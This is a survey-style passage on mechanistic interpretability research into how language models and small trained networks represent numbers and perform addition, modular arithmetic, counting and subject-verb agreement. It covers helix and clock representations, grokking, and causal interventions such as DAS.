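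Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers themselves. They found that a number a is stored approximately as the coordinates

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first coordinate grows with the number. Each value of T adds a circle, and increasing the number by T moves it once around that circle. The first coordinate and a circle together form a helix, like the thread of a screw. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 17, 27 and 37 are at the same point because they have the same last digit.

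Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. On the circle with T = 10, 17 is at 0.7 of a turn and 75 is at 0.5. The total is 1.2 turns, which ends at the same place as 0.2, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with T = 100, 0.17 and 0.75 of a turn make 0.92. A network can get the coordinates of the new angle by multiplying those of the old ones, since

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

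This method never needs a carry. It adds the whole numbers on every circle, and the larger circle already gives a position near 92.

Kantamneni and Tegmark support the helix representation with evidence from interventions. When they wrote a different number's helix coordinates into the network, the answer changed much as it did when they copied in that number's full activation. They have less evidence for the addition step, and they say they don't know exactly how the network produces the helix for the answer. The representation may also be less important in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the directions that best match such waves can change a model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions had 84% of the effect of the full subspace found by DAS. In Gemma4-12B-it, a recent Google model that reads both text and images,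 they had only 23%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and drew a graph of which features influence which others. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, around 92. The other responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which always gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

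A network with these two paths doesn't need a separate carry either. For 17 + 75, any estimate from 88 to 96 is good enough, because 92 is the closest number that ends in 2. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, however, it described the school textbook method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the graph of its internal steps. Some caution about the graph is warranted because it describes an approximation of the network, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked parts of their graphs with interventions on the original model.

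### A numerical code for the answer

Juan and colleagues studied what Gemma4-12B-it does with an answer after computing it. They gave the model additions and subtractions, as text or as pictures of text, with answers between 0 and 99. In each of the four conditions, they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace where a swap replaces the base input's answer with the source input's. The swaps produced the full predicted number in 69% to 86% of cases.

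Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 give 52. If the model stores 52 the same way however it gets there, a subspace found for one condition should also work in the others. Subspaces kept 77% of their effect on average when transferred between addition and subtraction in the same format, but only 53% when transferred between text and pictures for the same operation. The second figure rose to 91% when Juan and colleagues rotated the copied values and rescaled them by a single factor. They conclude that the model arranges numbers the same way for text and pictures but stores that arrangement in different directions.

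This model writes one digit at a time, but the subspace often holds the full answer before the model writes anything. This is how such a model can write a correct tens digit first. To test whether the subspace held more than the next digit, Juan and colleagues separated the nine directions that determine that digit from the other 13. They took two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only those 13 directions. The model still wrote the 5, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to that of the other number.

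These swaps took place at layer 43 of 48, by which point the language model has largely finished the calculation. The causal model is the trivial one, so the 52 could have come from a carry, a set of heuristics or a pair of parallel paths.

### Which accounts conflict

Much of the evidence for the heuristics account fits with the helix account, although Nikankin and colleagues deny that models use a general algorithm for arithmetic and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one. The two groups studied some of the same models. A neuron that reads from the circle with T = 10 responds to particular last digits, and a neuron that reads from the straight part of the helix responds to numbers above or below a certain size. Nikankin and colleagues would count both as heuristics, so the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with numbers that the network stores as a helix.

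The helix and heuristics accounts still differ on what the neurons achieve together. If the neurons add the angles accurately, the network has a general method for numbers in this range. But if each neuron covers only some patterns, some sums may have too few neurons that favour the right answer. The helix account doesn't yet explain how the network adds the angles, so the network might use heuristics to add them.

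The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this account, since one works with size and the other with last digits. But Haiku is a different model, and the resemblance doesn't show that it stores numbers on a helix.

These accounts conflict with the school method, and the account based on separate digit groups also conflicts with the one based on a rough estimate. A single well-chosen pair of sums could in principle distinguish all of them. The next table uses 17 + 75 = 92 as the base and 24 + 34 = 58, which has no carry, as the source. For the rough estimate, the table assumes that the estimate is centred on the true sum and that the network picks the nearest number with the right last digit.

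| What the swap copies from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 92 |
| The carry | 82 |
| The tens digit, in a network with separate digit groups | 52 |
| The ones digit, in a network with separate digit groups | 98 |
| The rough size, in a network with two parallel paths | 62 |
| The last digit, in a network with two parallel paths | 88 |
| The whole answer | 58 |

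With separate digit groups, the network puts the source's 8 after the base's 9 and answers 98. With parallel paths, it answers 88, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. Likewise, the nearest number to 58 that ends in 2 is 62. The pair used in the benchmark is much less informative because, with 11 + 71 as the source, copying the carry, the tens digit, the rough size or the whole answer would give 82 in every case.

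The evidence so far is against a simple carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, because DAS found nothing in either model that worked on random pairs. It doesn't settle whether models use digit groups or a rough estimate. Baeumel and colleagues' interventions changed single digits, which favours digit groups in the models they tested, but they didn't test Claude, and different models may add in different ways.

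Wrong answers also do little to show whether a model carries digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's errors were most often off by exactly 10. A missed carry would have this effect, since it turns 92 into 82. But a rough estimate that is slightly too low could also make 82 the nearest number ending in 2, and so could an inaccurate position on the circle with T = 100.

### Sums with written working

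Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, which had to answer without written working. Current frontier models are far more capable and often reason in writing before they answer. Dalton looked for the carry under conditions closer to those of frontier models, although still in a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers have published versions from several stages of training. Dalton tested one from after training on example answers and one from after the final stage, which rewarded correct answers.

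The model solved four-digit sums step by step. Dalton chose pairs where the carry into one column differed and the swap should change only the answer digit in that column. For instance, removing the carry into the tens column in 2317 + 1475 = 3792 should give 3782, with the other digits unchanged. A swap counted as a success only if the model gave the complete predicted answer.

At the end of the prompt, probes read the carry correctly 71% of the time in the earlier version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it in a random direction.

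Dalton then used Boundless DAS, the variant that learns the size of the subspace, at a point in the working just before the model reaches the relevant column. The best subspace took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, intervening on it produced the predicted answer once in the earlier version (1.6%) and eight times in the final version (12.5%). In a simpler experiment, copying the full layer 27 activations of the last eight tokens before the column never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

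These failures don't show that the model has no carry. Dalton warns that they could come from a carry spread over many tokens or stored non-linearly, a search in the wrong place, poor optimisation, or a wrong assumption about how the model adds. The location seems a particularly likely problem in the copying experiment, because layer 27 is near the end of the 32-layer network and the swap leaves unchanged everything that later tokens read from the layers below it.

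The model may also have written the carry down already. If the working contains "write 2, carry 1", the model can read the carry from there when it generates later tokens, and a swap just before the next column doesn't change that text. To test the role of the text, Dalton blocked the model from attending to parts of its working. Blocking only the step that uses a carry caused hardly more errors in the relevant digit than blocking a random step. When Dalton also blocked the step before it, where the model usually works out the carry, the final version of the model made more errors than when two random steps were blocked.

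When Olmo writes out its working, it seems to rely on something like the school method, with the carry stored in the text. The evidence comes from only 51 sums. Blocking the two steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing its answer, so Dalton doesn't attribute the whole effect to the carry.

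## Modular addition and counting in small networks trained from scratch

A small network trained from scratch on a single arithmetic task is easier to analyze than a pretrained language model. The most studied task of this kind is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p (the modulus). On a clock, p is 12, so 10 + 5 is 3.

The task is small enough to test a network on every pair of inputs, since there are only 12,769 pairs when p = 113. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks learn it in an odd way, which they named *grokking*. The network first memorises its training examples, while its accuracy on other pairs stays near chance. Long after its training accuracy has reached 100%, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to almost perfect. The network must by then have found a general method, and researchers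 wanted to know what it was.

### Addition by rotating around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the input pairs, and it began to generalise after about 10,000 passes through them.

The network turns each number into an angle, as in the helix account of pretrained models. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/p of a turn around a circle, so the angle of a is w·a with w = 2πk/p. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle for both inputs. It then multiplies them, as in that account, to get the angle of the sum:

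cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is largest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

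A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. For example, 3 + 5 is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1, 3 is at 3/7 of a turn, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 is at 5/7 of a turn, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first formula gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and the second gives 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 1/7 of a turn, which is the angle of 1. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates at frequency 1, at frequency 2, and for the two together.

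| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone scores the right answer highest, but by only 0.38. The two have different runners-up, so adding their scores increases the lead to 1.60. Combining frequencies matters much more when the modulus is larger. With p = 113, any single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

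### Evidence for the trigonometric algorithm

The frequencies are visible in the weights. Nanda and colleagues decomposed the table of input vectors into waves of every possible frequency. Only six had an appreciable size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn the network's 512 neurons into output scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The activations along these directions closely match the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which explain 93% to 98% of the variation.

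They then changed the network to see whether it depended on these waves. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, which was already tiny. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also deleted frequencies from the output scores. Deleting any one of the five seriously hurt performance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components were mostly noise, perhaps left over from memorising.

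When p is prime, the angle of a + b at any one frequency already determines the answer, so an interchange intervention that copies all of the angles from a source input would test only the trivial causal model, whose single variable is the sum. Copying the angle at just one frequency is more informative. Suppose the modulus is 7, the base input is 3 + 5 (answer 1) and the source input is 1 + 2 (answer 3). If we keep frequency 1 from the base and copy frequency 2 from the source, the highest score goes to 0, which is neither input's answer and which the trivial model couldn't explain.

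Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to study the sudden jump in accuracy. They measured the loss of saved versions of the network with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them made no difference to the loss on the training examples, so the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them raised the loss more and more, although accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. The general method therefore forms gradually, even though *grokking* looks sudden from outside. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes three stages for two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that aren't part of the solution.

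### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric algorithm requires the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it reads from one token by a weight that depends on the others. To test what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the second used a different method to get from the circles to the answer.

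Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that Nanda's group found the *clock*, and the new one the *pizza*. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies somewhere inside the circle, in the direction of half the angle of a + b or exactly opposite. The network then has to double that angle, which it can do without multiplying, since

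|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and its neurons can easily compute absolute values. The cost is an extra factor in the score of each candidate:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is the distance of the average from the centre of the circle. Two points close together have an average near the edge, but two points on nearly opposite sides have one near the centre, where directions are hard to tell apart. With a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, these four sums all have the answer 1:

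| Sum | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

This suggests a way to tell the algorithms apart from their outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. This ratio, which they call *distance irrelevance*, should be low for a network that uses the pizza algorithm, because the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

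A second measure compares the effects of slightly changing the vector for a and slightly changing the vector for b. In a network that only averages the two vectors, the effects should be identical, because the same change to either vector shifts the average equally. In a clock they generally differ, because each change is multiplied by a factor that depends on the other input. The similarity between the effects was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the ordinary one.

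The best evidence came from restricting the inputs to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. That network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

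Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the algorithm that the networks learned changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed a larger share for this change. Some networks may use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Those comparisons cover only networks that arranged the numbers in circles. By a strict criterion, 34% of one-layer networks did this, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of them unexplained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues' study as an example. That claim seems too strong, although a looser criterion would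 presumably count more networks as circular.

### One abstract algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13, then the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine the answer. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13.

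A prime modulus can't be split up like this, but waves can do something similar. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a few candidates, and only 1 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call such a list an *approximate coset*. The numbers 4, 1 and 5 are neighbours on the circle for frequency 2, where each step adds 4.

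On this account, a network learns a handful of frequencies, uses each to narrow down the possible answers, and outputs the answer that scores best across all of them. McCracken and colleagues also prove a bound on how many frequencies the network needs, assuming they are random. For p = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found the same slow growth in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

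They tested networks with one to four layers. In every architecture, nearly every first-layer neuron followed a simple wave in a and b. In networks without attention, replacing the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves kept accuracy at 100%. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders. This supports the comparison with the theorem, although the networks often learned just one such frequency alongside others that had no exact counterpart.

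Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, saying that networks with fixed and learned attention don't have distinct algorithms. They examined all the neurons for a given representation together and found the same shapes in both. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the older distinction and reports a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 for its networks, which puts them well on the clock side. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks without attention had weights of a qualitatively different form from the smooth waves found in earlier work. If that holds up, the assumption behind McCracken and colleagues' proof doesn't cover every network that learns the task.

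### When two networks have the same algorithm

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm should include. The clock and the pizza both start with the angles of a and b and end with waves that peak at a + b. A causal model whose intermediate variables are the angles of a + b fits both. Adding a variable for the product cos(wa)·cos(wb) makes the model fit only the clock. Removing all the intermediate variables leaves the trivial model, which fits every accurate network.

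So two accurate networks are always the same at some level of description. The claim that they are the same is interesting only if the shared description rules out other ways they could have worked. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm does this, since it rules out a memorised table and predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. But it leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, so the more detailed description is better for predicting which sums a damaged pizza network will get wrong.

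Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what separately trained networks have in common, without assuming that they use waves or circles. His method finds directions in which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive, then checks that the network works with only those directions and fails without them. He applied it to three two-layer transformers trained with p = 53. To see what the directions were for, he fitted a single linear rule for how the activations change when the sum goes up by 1.

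The rule had no clear structure until grokking, when it became a set of rotations. All three networks used rotations, but with different frequencies, so a description in terms of particular frequencies would have been true of only one network.

With continued training, the number of directions grew from about 15 to 50, and the number of rotations approached 26, the maximum for this modulus. Schiffman attributes this growth to weight decay, since spreading the computation over all frequencies keeps the total size of the weights down. When he turned weight decay off after grokking, the growth mostly stopped. His explanation seems to contradict the finding that weight decay prunes frequencies, but the two effects may occur at different times. Schiffman trained for about 25 times as long as his networks took to grok, compared with about four times in Nanda and colleagues' experiment.

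The late result is weaker evidence for rotation than the early one. Even if a network gave each of the 53 answers its own unrelated vector, some linear rule would still move every vector to the next one and return to the start after 53 steps. That rule would consist of exactly 26 rotations. With only 15 directions for 53 answers, unrelated vectors wouldn't usually allow such a rule, so the rotations that appear at grokking are stronger evidence of how the network adds.

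### Looking for a running count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to count. Each network read between 1 and 20 item tokens followed by a trigger token, then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The task comes from experiments with people whose languages lack number words. The training data contains no names for numbers, and it left out sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items. All the networks analysed got more than 99% of sequences right.

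The researchers wrote two programs that keep a running count. *Up-Down* has a variable, Count, that goes up by 1 for each item and down by 1 for each response. *Up-Up* counts the items and the responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs also have a variable for the current phase, reading or responding.

We can distinguish them by swapping values between two sequences. Suppose the base sequence has five items and the network has produced two responses, so it should produce three more. In the source sequence, the network has read seven items and produced no responses. If we copy Count from the source, it becomes 7 and the network should produce seven more responses. If we copy only the number of items, the network should produce five more, because it has already produced two of the seven.

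Grant and colleagues first tested two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, which it updates at each step. They used DAS to look for each variable in that vector. They counted a swap as a success only if the entire rest of the sequence matched the prediction. One version of the task used different tokens for the items and the responses, and the other used the same token for both.

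| Network and task | Count | Phase | Items (Up-Up) | Responses (Up-Up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 95% | 94% | 48% | 42% |
| LSTM, different tokens | 99% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| GRU, same token | 37% | 37% | 25% | 40% |
| LSTM, same token | 96% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

With different tokens, both kinds of network clearly keep a running count that goes up and then down, but they don't store it in individual neurons. In one LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both of their values gave the predicted result only 40% of the time.

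The count is also less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers, but the reason here may simply be that small numbers came up more often in training, since a network that counts to 15 passes through all of the smaller numbers on the way. Small numbers were also more common in the pairs used to train DAS.

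### Why the transformers keep no running count

The transformers had two layers. When Grant and colleagues looked for Count in the residual stream after the first layer, the IIA was only 11% to 13%. By a rough calculation, a location that the network doesn't use would score about 8%, because the two sequences sometimes have the same count anyway. When they replaced the entire vector at the latest token with one from another sequence, the network continued as it would have without the swap in 96% of cases. In a recurrent network, the same swap would replace all the information stored from earlier tokens.

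The difference follows from the architecture. In a transformer, information can move between tokens only through an attention layer. Updating a total one token at a time takes a layer for every step, so a network with two layers can't count to 20 this way. But each token can attend to all of the earlier tokens at once, so the network can recompute the total at any token.

This suggested a third program, in which every item has the value +1, every response has the value −1, and the network adds up all the values again at each step. When Grant and colleagues looked for these values, the IIA was 88% in transformers without information about token positions and 80% in transformers with it, probably because the latter could partly rely on position instead of counting. When the researchers scattered meaningless tokens among the items to make position less useful, the IIA rose to 94%.

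In a simpler, one-layer transformer, adding an extra response's contribution to the attention sum moved the stopping point as predicted every time. Despite the low scores for Count, a transformer may still represent the balance. It may compute the balance at one token, use it to decide whether to stop, and compute it again at the next. A swap at one token would then affect at most one decision, and the test would score it as a failure.

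### Variables that were not on the list

The GRUs that used the same token for items and responses solved the task, but neither running-count program fitted them. When Grant and colleagues let the alignment map stretch the activations as well as rotate them, the scores for these GRUs rose to between 97% and 99% for both programs, so the result didn't show which one the networks use. Count is the number of items minus the number of responses, and a more flexible map can apparently extract either description from the same activations.

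A plot of one GRU's activations suggested a different algorithm. After the trigger, its state returned to the start of a line and moved along it again. The step size depended on the number of items, apparently so that the state would reach the end of the line after the right number of responses. Grant and colleagues wrote a program that does this, but its IIA was only 58% with an ordinary rotation, so they still didn't have a causal model that clearly fitted.

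The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition uses none of the variables that a reasonable list of candidates would probably have included: the ordinary sum a + b, a check for whether it has reached p, and the sum with p subtracted if it has. Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by studying the weights, and only then could they predict what removing a frequency would do.

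## Subject-verb agreement and the number of the subject

In English, a present-tense verb must agree with its subject in number. "The key near the cabinets is" is correct because the subject, "key", is singular, although "cabinets" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb, has the opposite number from the subject, and can lead a speaker to say "are".

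Subject-verb agreement has long served as a test of grammar in language models, since a rule that looks only at neighbouring words gets it wrong. It also suits interventions because the agreement rule is as exact as the rules of arithmetic, and pretrained models already follow it most of the time, so researchers don't have to fine-tune them. Researchers usually just check whether the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

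### The causal model and its rivals

The simplest causal model has one intermediate variable, the number of the subject. The verb is "is" if this variable is singular and "are" if it is plural. A network could instead match the verb to the nearest noun, or to whichever number most of the nouns have. The table shows which verb each rule gives.

| Start of the sentence | Subject | Nearest noun | Majority of nouns |
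|---|---|---|---|
| The key near the cabinet | is | is | is |
| The key near the cabinets | is | are | tie |
| The key near the cabinets by the walls | is | are | are |
| The keys near the cabinets by the wall | are | is | are |

These rules give different answers, so ordinary testing can reject the last two as full accounts of a network that gets such sentences right. But other nouns might still influence a network that mostly follows the subject. Ordinary testing also can't show which number a particular location holds.

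The best pairs of sentences differ in the number of only one noun. If the base is "The key near the cabinets" and the source is "The keys near the cabinets", copying the subject's number should change the verb to "are", and copying the attractor's number should change nothing. If the source is instead "The key near the cabinet", copying the subject's number should change nothing. A source like "The keys near the cabinet" is less useful because both nouns differ from the base, so a swap that copies both numbers mixes their effects.

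Another rival hypothesis, harder to rule out, is that the network has separate mechanisms for different sentence structures, such as one for verbs right after the subject and another for verbs further away. Such a network would give the same answers as one with a single mechanism. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find where the network represents the subject's number in one kind of sentence and check whether the same location represents it in another.

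### A recurrent network and GPT-2

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a two-layer recurrent network that other researchers had trained on English text. The network chose the right verb in 78% of a set of difficult sentences, and in 71% of nonsense versions with the same grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read the number of the main verb from the network's activations at each word. In sentences the network got right, a probe on the second layer's memory was correct 91% of the time on average, compared with 65% in sentences it got wrong.

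They also trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at the other positions. Probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked at each other's positions, but probes trained on the subject did poorly elsewhere. The network apparently stores the number in one form when it processes the subject and in another from then until it reaches the verb.

In the sentences that the network got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the information about number was gone. But with only two possible answers, a probe that scores below chance predicts the wrong number more often than not. Since the attractor has the opposite number to the subject, the attractor's number seems more likely to have replaced the subject's.

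The probes had also done worse on these sentences at the subject, before any attractor appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore used the probes to adjust the activations just after the network processed the subject, and reported a large increase in the network's accuracy. This was an early demonstration that a network uses at least some of the information a probe detects.

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, moved on to transformers. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models on 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. These included verbs right after the subject ("The athlete confuses"), verbs after one or two adverbs ("The kids gently admire"), and verbs after an attractor ("The mother behind the cars approves"). Their first measure was the effect of changing the subject's number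 in the prompt:

total effect = (right verb ÷ wrong verb, singular subject) × (right verb ÷ wrong verb, plural subject) − 1

Here "right verb" and "wrong verb" mean the probabilities of those verbs. If a model prefers the right verb by 50 to 1 after "The athlete" and by 40 to 1 after "The athletes", the total effect is 1,999. GPT-2's average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. Adverbs between the two raised the averages, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, while phrases containing another noun lowered them. The total effect therefore depends more on which words separate the subject and verb than on how many there are.

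Other nouns affected how strongly GPT-2 preferred the right verb, even where it chose correctly. For a given subject, the preference was stronger when the other noun had the same number. This was true even when the other noun came before the subject. In "The friend that the lawyers like", the verb agrees with "lawyers", not "friend". Replacing "friend" with "friends" still greatly strengthened the preference for the right verb if the subject was plural, and greatly weakened it if the subject was singular. A causal model whose only variable is the subject's number predicts the right verb but not these differences in preference.

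Finlayson and colleagues then set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had with the other subject, which is an interchange intervention on a single neuron. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, they found evidence of two mechanisms, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. They found just one in XLNet, which learns from text in many different word orders. The most important neurons overlapped more between sentence structures that people would consider similar.

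This is evidence against a single mechanism in GPT-2, but the model might still use a single variable. Swapping single neurons can miss a variable that the network spreads over many neurons, and two sets of neurons might write the same variable to the same direction. In 2023, Hao and Linzen looked for such a direction in BERT and found that its verb forms depend on a linear encoding of the subject's number.

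### CausalGym and control labels

CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding the features that control a language model's grammar. It uses templates to generate pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "The key" and "The keys". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) report in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* that DAS consistently did best on CausalGym, and they follow it in using DAS with a single direction in their own experiments.

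They also used CausalGym's measure instead of IIA. The measure compares the odds of the source's verb over the base's verb before and after the swap:

effect = (odds of "are" over "is" after the swap) / (odds of "are" over "is" before it)

This measure detects small effects that IIA would miss, but a large value doesn't mean the answer changed. If the odds of "are" against "is" rise from 1:20 to 1:2, the effect is tenfold, but "is" is still the more likely verb.

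DAS can find directions that push a network toward particular words without representing anything, as the experiments on untrained networks showed. To check for this, researchers can run a control with random labels, in which they keep "The man" and "The men" but measure the effect on two unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". A direction that represents number shouldn't affect the choice between those words.

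Another control applies the swap to a different grammatical task. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald studied sentences where a phrase has moved from its usual place, as in "I know who the man liked", and used agreement as the control. Directions they learned on one such construction worked well on others, but had significantly less effect on agreement. This shows that DAS can find directions specific to one kind of grammar, though it doesn't show how a model handles agreement.

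### One direction in six language models

In February 2026, Schiffman studied subject-verb agreement in six pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), using the method he had used on modular addition. He used 1,200 prompts and measured how strongly each model preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was" at the last token. In each model, one direction in a late layer far outweighed all the others.

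The table shows what happened when he kept only that direction, removed it, or flipped it so that singular became plural and plural became singular. Each score is the chance that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a random plural subject than after a random singular one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Unchanged | Only the direction kept | Direction removed | Direction flipped |
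|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 99% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 92% | 98% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 92% | 21% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89% | 98% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 95% | 21% | 8% |

For example, after "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

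The scores with the direction removed, 10% to 24%, are surprisingly low. If the direction held all of the model's information about number, removing it should leave a score of about 50%. The lower scores mean that the remaining activations favour the wrong verb. The other noun in these prompts, the attractor, always has the opposite number to the subject, so the most likely explanation is that the remaining activations carry its influence. This would also explain why every model did better with only the direction kept than with all of its activations.

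On this reading, the models add a strong signal from the subject to a weaker one from the attractor. One variable then explains most of their correct answers, but explaining their errors requires a second. Schiffman also ran control prompts in which the numbers of the two nouns varied independently. The direction was again sufficient and necessary, so the result doesn't depend on the two nouns having opposite numbers.

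It is less clear that the direction represents the number of the *subject*. It is found very late in each model, in layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5. By then the prediction of the next word is almost complete, so the direction could instead mean "use a plural verb" rather than "the subject is plural". Both interpretations predict the same result for every swap.

Finding a single direction is also less remarkable so close to the output. Schiffman's measure is one number, the preference for plural verbs. In GPT-2 Large, he found the direction at a point where only a linear step remains before the output, so only one direction could affect that number. In the other models, the remaining steps are non-linear, so more directions could have mattered, but the second direction had at most a fortieth of the first's weight.

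The best evidence that the direction represents more than a choice between four verbs comes from longer texts. Schiffman flipped the direction while the models were writing, at each step just strongly enough to reverse their preference among "is", "are", "was" and "were". GPT-2 Medium wrote "that all men is created equal", an error the procedure was designed to produce. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote "artificial intelligence have" and "we has", although Schiffman had not used "have" or "has" to find the direction.

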